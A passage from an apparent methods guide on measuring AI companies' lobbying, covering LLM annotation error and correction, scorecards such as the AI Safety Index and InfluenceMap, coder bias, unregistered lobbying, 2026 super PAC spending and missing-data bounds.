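Repeating one prompt with one model tests only one of the choices a researcher makes. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the other choices matter. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies, had 18 language models redo them with different prompts, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong when it differed from the one reached using human labels.

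The best models tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. The most common mistake was missing a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models. Coding lobbying letters is probably closer to classifying ideology and framing, since coders also have to judge what an author is arguing for.

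Part of that error rate is an artefact of significance testing. When the evidence for a difference is close to the conventional threshold, a few changed labels can make it "not significant" even though the estimate hardly moves, and error rates there approached 70%. Baumann and colleagues also treat human labels as the truth, although people make mistakes too. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025, but this may reduce the risk less than expected, because a model's performance on the coding task accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk.

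The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1%. Yet Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher who tried the available models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and could reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. Careful drafting helps little on average because no wording is reliably better than the others, but each wording gives slightly different labels, so someone who tries enough of them can choose the result. A research team might do this innocently by adjusting the prompt until the findings look sensible.

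Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found in three datasets that the choice of measurement could change the sign of an estimated effect. They recommend comparing several models, running the same task several times and reporting the spread of results. They also describe experiments by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who reran the same coding tasks over several months. Labels from closed models, which are available only through the developer's servers, varied more from run to run than labels from crowds of human workers. Labels from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, varied less than the human labels.

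Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think this comparison is partly unfair to the models, because Barrie and colleagues compared several models but used a single pool of human coders. Three newly hired groups of research assistants might also disagree with each other. The complaint is reasonable and also applies to most agreement scores in lobbying research, each of which comes from one small team working together.

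### Correcting machine labels with a hand-coded sample

Researchers can use a small hand-coded sample to correct the model's estimate for the whole archive. Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments on an AI rule and marks 40% as opposed. The researchers draw 500 comments at random and code them by hand. The model had marked 210 of these (42%) as opposed, but the researchers mark 250 (50%). The model therefore understates opposition by about 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the archive is 48%.

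The corrected estimate is also more precise than one from the hand-coded sample alone. Suppose the model missed 50 of the opponents in the sample and wrongly marked 10 other comments as opposed. The margin of error would then be about 3 percentage points, compared with more than 4 without the machine labels. The gain depends on the model's accuracy. If the model in this example had been wrong on about a quarter of the comments, with its errors evenly split between missed opponents and comments wrongly marked as opposed, the machine labels would have added nothing.

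The two best-known methods of this kind are prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both extend the same idea to more complicated statistics, such as the effect of company size on opposition. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for each. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that the correction is more efficient if researchers keep the model's probabilities for each label, such as 55% "oppose" and 45% "amend", instead of only the most likely label. But *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that researchers have no formula for predicting when a correction will beat coding more documents by hand.

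The hand-coded sample must be random, or at least the researchers must know each document's chance of selection. The 391 lines on which two coders agreed are unsuitable because they would make GPT-4's errors look smaller than they are. A simple random sample may also contain too few examples of a rare code. If 4% of positions are opposed, a sample of 500 contains only about 20 opposed positions. The researchers can instead draw 250 documents from those the model marked "oppose" and 250 from the rest, then weight each document according to its chance of selection.

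Baumann and colleagues found that correction brought false positives down to the expected level but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that correction made estimates less precise, but they recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open-weight models. A study of a single AI bill, with perhaps 200 letters, would do better to code them all by hand. The case for machine labels is stronger for millions of comments or lobbying entries.

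The methods also assume that the human codes are right, but codes for lobbying documents normally contain errors. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) deals with samples with such errors. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that correction also can't settle how to define a category. If the codebook counts "support if amended" as support, correction improves the estimate under that rule, but a team with the opposite rule will get a different number.

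That paper also discusses texts that lack the information a definition requires. For example, an expert cannot determine Birch's position from a report that lists only "matters related to" a bill. One version of design-based supervised learning has a panel of experts vote on such cases and adds their disagreement to the estimate's uncertainty. For lobbying reports, a code for "position not stated" would often be more accurate than a vote.

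### What to archive when a model may be withdrawn

Companies regularly retire their language models, and other teams may then be unable to rerun studies that used them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that 77.7% of the language models cited in a collection of biomedical papers were commercial ones, whose developers generally don't promise to preserve old versions. Some products change without any visible version number.

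According to *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), Barrie, Palmer and Spirling advise researchers to prefer open-weight models stored locally, to use closed models only with a good reason, and to repeat their own coding over time and report how much it varies. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely answer, reduces the variation but does not always remove it in closed models. In the emotion analysis study, Google's Gemini Flash still varied by an average of just under 0.2 points on a nine-point scale.

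A team that codes lobbying documents with a language model should archive:

- the exact text of each document or line that it gave the model
- the full prompt, the required format of the answer, and every other prompt and model it tried
- the model's full version name, the date of each run and settings such as temperature
- the model's raw answers from every run, including any probabilities
- the hand-coded sample, with each coder's original codes and each document's chance of selection.

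A paper can misreport even the model's version. Kim and colleagues' main text gives the GPT-4 version as "2023-09-01-preview", but their appendix shows that this was the version of the interface they used to reach the model, which was "gpt-4-1106-Preview". They put their input and output data in a public archive, so readers can compare any label with the line it came from without using GPT-4. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina print both of their prompts in full but provide their data and code only on request.

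Raw answers let others check the original labels, but not whether a different model would have done better. To test that, a later team can run a new model on the hand-coded texts and compare its labels with the human codes, even after the original model is no longer available.

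## Coded news reports and company scorecards

Letters, comments and lobbying reports contain only what organisations chose to disclose or had to disclose. Journalists also report private meetings, donations, jobs for former officials and threats to leave a country, and researchers can code news articles much as they code letters. Scorecards combine many kinds of evidence about each company into a grade. Both methods can capture more of what companies do than a single archive, but they leave more to the coder's judgement.

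### 100 articles and 27 labels

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry bends the rules, or the officials who make them, to its own interests. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which AI companies do this, including lobbying, private meetings with regulators, the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, disregarding existing laws, hyping technologies and "playing victim", which means complaining of unfair rules.

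Two annotators from the team independently read the same 100 news articles. They recorded every mechanism they found and copied out the passage that supported it, or marked the article "no capture". Before any discussion, their labels were identical for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped any label that one of them still thought the evidence did not support. This left 249 agreed instances, about 2.5 per article.

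Requiring an exact match is a strict test because each article involves 27 yes-or-no decisions, one per label. Two annotators who agreed on 95% of those decisions would produce identical lists for only about a quarter of the articles (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). The 21 identical lists would fit an agreement rate of about 94% per label. Most of the decisions are easy, though, because a typical article shows only two or three mechanisms. After correction for chance, 94% agreement gives a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.66.

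The 35 articles with no label in common are more worrying. If the annotators had agreed on 94% of decisions, with mistakes spread evenly, only about 15 articles would have had no shared label. The calculation is rough because it treats all labels as equally common, but it suggests that the true alpha was below 0.66. The annotators still did much better than chance. They shared at least one label on 65% of articles, compared with about 31% for two people who each picked three labels at random.

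The 44 overlapping articles are hard to interpret because they include both near-matches and lists with one label in common out of five. In two cases about copyright and privacy, both annotators chose "disregard existing laws", but only one added "misinterpret laws", because the company also said it had acted legally. A better measure would divide the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels the two annotators used between them. In these two cases, it would give 0.5 if the annotators chose no other labels. Krippendorff's alpha can use such a measure in place of a simple match or mismatch.

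Other disagreements came from missed evidence or unclear definitions. One article reported a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up. One annotator labelled it "economic coercion of government" and the other did not. The team then limited that label to explicit threats and removed it from the article.

Discussion fixes such mistakes, but the 249 instances have no agreement score. Birhane and colleagues published only the agreement from before the discussion. The annotators held their first discussions live. Later, one raised cases and the other accepted the labels or proposed changes, which makes it easy to go along with a colleague. A second pair could test the final labels by coding 30 of the articles, settling their own disagreements and comparing their agreed list with the original.

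### How the choice of articles changed the results

The 100 articles came from two sources. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 at random from 100 that experts had shared in a private discussion forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News for three periods around AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters articles, because Reuters was rated the most reliable in an analysis of news sites. They then filtered the headlines by keyword and sampled from the 181 articles that looked relevant.

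| | Experts' collection (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| No capture | 0% | 15% |
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Lobbying appeared in 10 of the experts' 25 articles and 2 of the 75 from Reuters, or 12% overall. With 50 articles from each source, the same rates would have given about 21%. Neither figure shows how common lobbying is, because the researchers chose the mix of sources.

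The experts' collection overstates capture because the team deliberately gathered articles about it. The Reuters set probably understates lobbying. Its headline filter required at least one word from a list that included "antitrust", "summit" and the names of several companies, but not "lobby" or "Anthropic". The three periods it covers also miss the campaign for a veto of SB 1047 in August and September 2024 and the final votes on SB 53 a year later.

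The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as published around the summits and the EU negotiations, but the researchers selected only the Reuters articles on that basis. They are more careful in their paper, where they state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs.

The labels also record tactics but not positions, so lobbying for a safety rule gets the same label as lobbying against it. The list includes "playing victim" but has no label for a fair complaint about a rule. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for measuring opposition.

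### The lobbying indicator in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. One indicator, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", covers lobbying. The institute's staff collect each company's public statements, consultation responses, testimony and trade association activity, and group this material mostly by the law it concerns. Seven outside experts then grade the companies, although not every expert grades every area.

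The experts grade lobbying as one of ten indicators in "Information Sharing", an area that also covers matters such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. They give one grade for the whole area, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas. If the experts weighted all ten indicators equally, lobbying would account for one-sixtieth of the overall grade, and moving from the worst possible grade on lobbying to the best would add about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. By comparison, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points.

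Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The grades do not measure lobbying specifically, but the experts evidently considered it, since the index recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their safety commitments.

The evidence on lobbying is more useful than the grades, but the index is inconsistent in how it attributes trade associations' positions to companies. For Illinois's SB 315, it lists the Computer & Communications Industry Association's (CCIA) opposition under both Google and Meta because both are members. For California's SB 53, it lists opposition from another association, TechNet, under Google but gives Meta "no public stance". CCIA had also opposed SB 53 unless amended, so under the rule used for Illinois,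 that opposition would also have been listed under Meta.

The index also needs a rule for when an executive's words or actions count as the company's. It counts Elon Musk's post in favour of SB 1047 as evidence about xAI, the AI company he runs. Under OpenAI, it lists Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped to found, along with a company executive's statement that OpenAI does not directly fund such groups. A stricter rule would leave xAI with no position on SB 1047 and remove the group from OpenAI's record.

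Some entries have very little information. Mistral's contains only a remark by its chief executive that the EU's AI Act is "far from ideal" but workable. Birhane and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, but the entry omits this. The entry for the Chinese developer Z.ai is blank. Each expert has to decide whether a blank means that the company did not lobby or that nobody found the evidence.

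Several links in the July 2025 version of the Future of Life Institute's table, and a few in the 2026 version, contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses it supplies. The tag suggests that somebody used ChatGPT to find articles about OpenAI, one of the graded companies, and its competitors, though it does not show that the chatbot wrote any of the entries.

The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how well they agreed. An average of C could mean that all the experts chose C, or that half chose A and half chose F. Publishing the grades without names would solve this.

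### InfluenceMap's climate scores

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, has scored companies' lobbying on climate policy since 2015. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a much more detailed procedure than the AI Safety Index uses. Staff score each piece of evidence, such as a consultation response or a chief executive's speech, against an external benchmark. For general questions, the benchmark comes from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. For a specific policy, it is usually the government's own proposal.

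| Score | Position on a government proposal |
|---|---|
| +2 | Strongly supports it or wants it strengthened |
| +1 | Supports it in general terms |
| 0 | Unclear |
| −1 | Does not support it, or supports it with major conditions that would weaken it |
| −2 | Opposes it |

This scale would handle some of the hard cases from SB 1047 well. Anthropic's July 2024 "support if amended" letter, with 15 requested changes, would score −1 and OpenAI's letter −2. But Anthropic's August 2024 letter, in which the company judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, could score 0 or +1, and coders might well disagree.

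InfluenceMap combines the scores into an Organisation Score from 0 (full opposition) to 100 (full support). Consultation responses and statements by senior management count most, and evidence on specific policies counts more than general statements. Staff also rate the importance of each item from 0 to 10. Newer evidence counts more, and evidence over five years old doesn't count.

If InfluenceMap finds no evidence from a source for a company, it shares that source's weight among the others, so a company can score higher by staying silent. Suppose a consultation response counts three times as much as a website, and the −2 to +2 scale converts evenly to 0–100. A company with a +2 on its website and a −2 in a consultation scores 25. One that makes the same website statement but sends no consultation response scores 100, even if it opposes the policy in private.

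A separate score, Engagement Intensity, measures how active a company is, whichever side it takes. According to InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions*, scores above 12 indicate active engagement, scores above 25 indicate strategic engagement, and a company below 5 gets no Organisation Score. That cutoff prevents some of the misleading scores that silence can produce. Engagement Intensity is closer to a measure of lobbying effort than of strength of opposition, but it isn't purely either. It adds up the public evidence, taking account of each item's importance, age and position on the −2 to +2 scale. It does not include lobbying spending, so Birch, the invented company that spent $2 million without stating a position, might not register.

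InfluenceMap scores trade associations in the same way and combines their results into a separate Relationship Score for each member company. It weights each group by its influence and the strength of the company's link to it. A board seat strengthens the link, and public disagreement weakens it. In InfluenceMap's worked example, a company belongs to six groups that score between 10% and 90%, and its Relationship Score is 48%. This weighting is better than counting every member of an opposing group as an opponent, although the ratings of influence and link strength both depend on judgement.

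InfluenceMap's methodology says the system should give "identical and replicable" results whoever does the scoring, but it reports no test in which two people scored the same evidence independently. Such a test would be easy to run because InfluenceMap publishes the quotation behind each score, a comment explaining it and a link to the source. Another team could hide the scores, recode a few hundred items and calculate alpha. InfluenceMap also invites corrections, but companies have more reason to report scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

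Applying the method to AI would require a different benchmark, because no body with the IPCC's standing has set out which AI rules are needed. If government proposals were the only benchmark, a company would score +2 for supporting a plan to abolish safety rules. InfluenceMap uses a government proposal as the benchmark only if industry has not already significantly changed it, and this rule would transfer well to AI. A scorecard for SB 315 would therefore compare companies' demands with an early draft, so a company could not earn full marks for endorsing a bill it had helped to weaken.

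### Coders who care about the answer

All three projects have an interest in what their results show. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat regulatory capture as an emergency, and the annotators belonged to the team that wrote the list of mechanisms. InfluenceMap describes its mission as "to drive ambitious action by corporations and governments" on climate and biodiversity, although it states in its methodology that it takes no position on government policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, and in the scorecard area that includes lobbying, two of the ten indicators reward companies for endorsing its statement on superintelligence and for answering its survey. One of its seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

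An agreement score can't detect a bias that the coders share. Suppose that 40 of 100 letters clearly oppose a bill, 40 clearly support it and 20 are ambiguous. Two campaigners who read every ambiguous letter as opposition would report 60% opposed, and two industry lobbyists who read none of them as opposition would report 40%, both with perfect agreement. Having a stake in the issue does not necessarily make a coder's scores wrong, though, and people without strong views may not know enough to code the material.

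Blind coding can reduce this bias. A colleague who will not code the letters removes names, logos and product names, mixes in letters from supporters and numbers each letter. The coders should not know the study's hypothesis or the bill's outcome. After coding, they guess who wrote each letter, and if they are often right, the blinding has failed. This is a real risk with AI companies, because few organisations could have written some of these letters. A team can extract the individual requests from the letters, so that coders grade only the text of each request, such as "extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days".

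Researchers can also measure the bias by giving the same letter to two groups of coders under different company names. If coders score the letter −1 when it is attributed to Anthropic and −2 when it is attributed to Meta, they are judging the company as well as the text. The test is easier to run on a language model, and is worth running whenever the model's developer is among the companies being coded.

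When coders can't be blinded, a team could pair a coder from an industry association with one from a safety group. They would probably agree less often than two colleagues would, but their agreement would be much stronger evidence. The team could also use their disagreements to identify which codes depend on the coder's politics.

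## Opposition that leaves no record

Better coding can't reveal a company's position if the company left no record of it. Dogwood, the invented firm with no recorded position on the AI testing bill, may have no view of it, or its chief executive may have phoned the sponsor to object. The two cases look the same in a dataset built from documents.

Much of the industry influence that worries experts would leave few documents. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy specialists from universities, government and civil society. Thirteen mentioned advocacy aimed at legislators, which testimony, letters and lobbying reports partly capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards some problems and away from others, or supplying the metrics that later become the default. Ten mentioned influence over academic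 research. These counts don't measure how often any of this happens, and none of the interviewees came from industry, but the most commonly used archives clearly cover only part of what the experts described.

### Lobbyists who never register

Some companies do not appear in the federal lobbying reports because they fall below the filing thresholds. Many people who are paid to work on policy also never register. To estimate how many, the political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas drew a random sample of 367 of the 31,967 entries for 2012 in Lobbyists.info, a commercial directory of people who work in government affairs. LaPira describes how students then searched the internet for information on each person. Excluding federal employees and election professionals left 285 lobbyists. The slides for the project, *Shadow Lobbyists*, give the breakdown.

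| Status in 2012 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered and active | 136 | 47.7% |
| Registered but inactive | 52 | 18.2% |
| Unregistered | 97 | 34.0% |

Scaling the sample up to the whole directory gives about 11,850 active registered lobbyists and 13,000 others. The first estimate is reassuringly close to the true number of registered lobbyists that year, 12,389. LaPira and Thomas concluded in *Shadow Lobbyists and the Revolving Door* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) that unregistered lobbyists outnumbered registered ones. But with a sample of 285, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so it is safer to conclude that the two groups were roughly equal in size.

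LaPira also estimates that organisations spent about $6.7 billion on lobbying that year, twice the $3.3 billion they disclosed. The estimate assumes that an unregistered lobbyist costs as much as a registered one, about $268,000 a year. If unregistered lobbyists cost half as much, the total would be about $5 billion.

Some of these people had a good reason not to file. One lobbyist told Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) that he had not reported his work for 2012 because most of it was at state level. But d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) found signs that others do lobby in Washington. When former congressional officials join a lobbying firm without registering, the firm's lobbying revenue rises by 10 to 20%, mostly through new clients. This is about as much as a registered lobbyist of median skill brings in. The officials may be keeping within the law, since someone with the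 right contacts can be very valuable to a client while spending less than a fifth of their time on lobbying. If the firm reports the extra revenue, the spending data remain complete but don't show who did the lobbying.

### Contacts before a rule is proposed

Federal agencies often talk privately with companies long before they publish a proposed rule. Lawyers call these conversations ex parte contacts. Some departments require officials to summarize each one in the docket once a proposal is out, but not while they are still drafting the rule.

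Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, measured these early contacts by telephone survey. She studied 19 rules from seven federal transport agencies, on subjects such as school bus safety and reports of vehicle defects. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency asks the public questions before it drafts a proposal, so she could survey people who had commented early. Her team tried to reach 230 of them, and 133 took part. When asked whether they had also communicated with officials outside their written comments, 49 of the 126 who answered (39%) said they had, usually face to face.

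Coders then compared each advance notice with the agency's next document to see whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation, and whether each commenter had wanted that change. The estimated chance that the agency moved in the direction a commenter wanted was 58% without a private contact and 82% with one. Contacts may have caused some of this difference, but people may also seek meetings when they already expect to be heard.

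Agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules, six before formally proposing them. Studies that begin with the proposed rule would miss these six. For withdrawn rules, the chance of getting the desired outcome was 43% without private contact and 84% with it, compared with 64% and 82% for rules that agencies completed. (The article's footnotes swap these two pairs of figures, as its regression table shows.) The figures for withdrawn rules rest on only 41 people, and Yackee treats them as suggestive.

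Yackee's survey left out anyone who phoned an official but never sent a comment. She thinks there were few such people, because a group that might later sue wants its objections on file. Nonrespondents were also more likely than respondents to have a Washington-area address (36% against 23%). If professional lobbyists are more likely to call officials and less likely to answer surveys, the true share with private contacts is above 39%.

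Not all hidden contact is industry opposition, however. Only 15 of the 49 people with private contacts were from businesses or trade associations. Another 19 were from government bodies, mostly state transport departments, and they rated their own influence higher than those from businesses did.

### Meetings during White House review

Companies get another chance to lobby after the comment period closes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, reviews most of the important rules before agencies issue them, and outside groups can ask to meet its staff. Critics complained in the 1980s that business groups were using these meetings to influence rules in secret. In 1993 President Clinton ordered OMB to log the meetings publicly and disclose any written material it received from outside.

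Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. They used software to compare the draft each agency submitted with the rule it published. Lobbying was associated with larger changes to the text. Rules were also more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

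Industry is also the main user of this channel. An earlier count found that 65% of participants in these meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*.

Alder could therefore send a mild comment to the docket and argue for much deeper cuts at OMB. A coder who read only the docket would underestimate how strongly Alder opposed the rule. The log would show the meeting, but not Alder's demands unless Alder had handed over a document. State bills such as SB 53 and SB 315 never go through OMB review.

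### Leaving it to an association

A company can also oppose a rule by paying dues to a trade association that argues against it on the company's behalf. Cedar signed its association's letter. If it had signed nothing, a coder could not safely have called it an opponent, because members sometimes disagree with their association, as Anthropic did over chip exports. However, coding silent members as neutral would let any company keep its opposition out of the data by saying nothing.

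If a company has no recorded position but belongs to an association that opposes a rule, it is better to record it as "position unknown, member of an opposing association". A researcher can then calculate opposition with and without these companies and report both figures.

### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

A study of lobbying reports would also miss election spending, which is recorded in filings to the Federal Election Commission. Much of this spending goes through super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums to spend on elections if they act independently of the candidates.

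Two networks did most of the AI spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Published totals vary widely because they count different things. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) adds up gifts from companies and individuals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces money between committees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyses spending on races up to late October, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total published two days after the vote.

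| What the figure counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies and key individuals to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Money received by Leading the Future | $125 million | Koltai |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First | $40 million | Koltai |
| Spending by both networks in the primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
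| Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |

Adding these rows together would count the same money several times. A dollar given to Leading the Future can move to Think Big, its arm for Democratic candidates, and then pay for an advertisement. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch*, the tracker behind the $79 million figure, that its totals for contributions, receipts and spending show the same money at three stages. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives another common total, $250 million, which combines spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs and is more than three times the amount for AI alone.

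The source of political money is often unclear. Leading the Future's $125 million came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, so a dataset organised by company would show nothing from OpenAI. Public First Action does not have to name its donors. It passed $24.3 million to three super PACs, but Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its money on condition that none of it was spent on elections. If that condition covers all $40 million Anthropic gave, the $24.3 million came from other donors, whom the super PACs' filings do not identify.

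Corporations can hide donors as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The advertisements reveal little about their funders' positions on AI, since many never mention it. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's money paid for one praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the committees also have generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" would miss most of this.

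Some industry-linked money supports safety rules. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million campaigning against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly two-thirds of the industry-linked money in the race. A study of opposition should therefore count Leading the Future's money separately from Public First's.

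The $79 million also leaves out state elections, although states have passed the main AI safety laws. Meta has funded super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### What 150 silent firms could mean

Whether these gaps distort a finding depends on why the firms are missing. Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on things the researcher can observe. Suppose small firms comment less often than large ones because they have no policy staff, but supporters and opponents of the same size comment equally often. The small firms that commented can then stand in for the small firms that didn't. (The term is misleading, since the gaps in this example are far from random.)

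Data are "missing not at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. This would be the case if, among firms of the same size, opponents were more likely to comment than supporters. Researchers can't tell whether this is so from the recorded positions alone, because they would need to know the missing ones.

Suppose a proposed rule affects 200 firms. Fifty go on record, and 40 of those oppose it, so the recorded opposition rate is 80%. The true share among all 200 depends on what the other 150 think.

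| Assumption | Opponents among all 200 firms | True share |
|---|---|---|
| No silent firm opposes the rule | 40 | 20% |
| Opponents are three times as likely as others to go on record | 114 | 57% |
| Silent firms resemble those on record | 160 | 80% |
| Opponents are half as likely as others to go on record | 178 | 89% |
| Every silent firm opposes the rule | 190 | 95% |

Without any assumption about the silent firms, the share of opponents could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. The 57% estimate assumes that opponents are three times as likely as other firms to go on record. The ratio of opponents to others on record is 40 to 10, or 4. Dividing by three gives a ratio of 1.33 among all firms, which means about 57% are opponents. Under this assumption, about 35% of the 114 opponents spoke up, compared with about 12% of the 86 others.

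### When the record overstates or understates opposition

The record overstates opposition when opponents are more likely to speak up than everyone else. This seems likely for letters and comments on a rule that imposes costs, because a firm that can live with the rule has little reason to write. Trade associations add to the imbalance by recruiting signatures for their side.

The record understates opposition when opponents have reason to keep quiet. A company that advertises its commitment to safety may not want its name on a letter against a safety bill, particularly if it can get a meeting instead. Opposition that succeeds early also tends to go unrecorded, as with the rules that agencies withdrew in Yackee's study and the bills that died in committee, which MapLight covers thinly.

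Large firms seem to say little in public about their own interests. Conway and colleagues collected 9,917 public stances by large US companies on nine divisive issues, including climate change, immigration and abortion. Only 3% supported a policy by citing the company's interests, and firms' stance-taking was only weakly related to their lobbying or campaign contributions. None of the issues was AI, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that a publicly silent company isn't lobbying.

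The same dataset may overrepresent small firms that signed an association's letter and omit the largest developers, which have direct access to officials. The total could then be about right even though the comparison between small and large firms is badly wrong.

Gaps in the record can also create false trends. If Alder stops writing letters and its executives start giving to a super PAC, a chart based on letters will show its opposition fading. Researchers sometimes create gaps themselves, for example by discarding short comments, but these are easy to measure because the discarded documents still exist.

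### Remedies and what they assume

#### Bounds

The 20% and 95% in the example are bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. They require no assumption about why firms stayed silent, but they depend on correct codes for the 50 firms on record and an accurate list of the firms affected. That list can be hard to draw up. If the rule affects only 120 firms, the bounds become 33% and 92%.

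Researchers can narrow the bounds by adding an explicit assumption. If opponents are at least as likely as others to go on record, but no more than three times as likely, the true share lies between 57% and 80%. Readers who think three times is too low can recalculate the range with a higher number.

#### Weighting

Weighting gives more influence to underrepresented kinds of firm. Suppose that 40 of the 200 firms are large and 160 are small. Thirty large firms went on record and 27 of them (90%) opposed the rule, while 20 small firms went on record and 13 (65%) opposed it. Applying those rates to all the firms gives 36 large opponents and 104 small ones, so the estimated share of firms opposed falls from 80% to 70%.

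This works only if the data are missing at random once size is taken into account. If small opponents are more likely to speak than small supporters, 70% is still too high. Haeder and Yackee used a selection model, which first estimates what leads groups to lobby on a rule and then allows for this when estimating how much the rule changed. Such models depend on describing the decision to lobby correctly, and they work best when some factor affects that decision but not the outcome.

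#### Overlap between lists

Researchers can estimate how many opponents left no record by comparing two lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose that 30 opponents signed letters, 25 sent comments and 15 did both, which makes 40 recorded opponents. Of the 25 who sent comments, 15 (60%) also signed letters. If 60% of all opponents signed letters, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 opponents in total, ten of whom left no record.

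The method assumes that appearing on one list does not change a firm's chance of appearing on the other. In practice, a firm with a policy team probably appears on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out firms that never go on record, like Dogwood, because they have no chance of appearing on either list. This may explain why the method gives 50 opponents where the "three times as likely" assumption gave 114.

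Missed name matches have the opposite effect. If the team failed to recognise five of the 15 firms on both lists, the overlap would fall to ten and the estimate would rise to 75. A matching program that reduces false matches by missing more real ones, as the CHORUS team's did, is therefore a poor choice here.

Conway and colleagues used a simpler comparison to test their coverage. They checked whether their dataset included the stances in smaller existing collections, and concluded that they had missed fewer than 10%. The comparison is good evidence about reported stances, but it can't detect stances that never became public.

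#### Records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for emails, calendars and meeting notes. Researchers who use these records assume that officials wrote down their contact with industry, that the agency searched properly and that it did not withhold the relevant pages. Congress is exempt from the Act, so requests won't uncover a phone call to a bill's sponsor.

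Researchers who request records only for rules that caused a scandal will find many private contacts and may conclude that such contacts are typical. Requesting the same records for a random sample of rules, including some that agencies dropped, would give a better estimate of how common these contacts are.

#### Registers of officials' meetings

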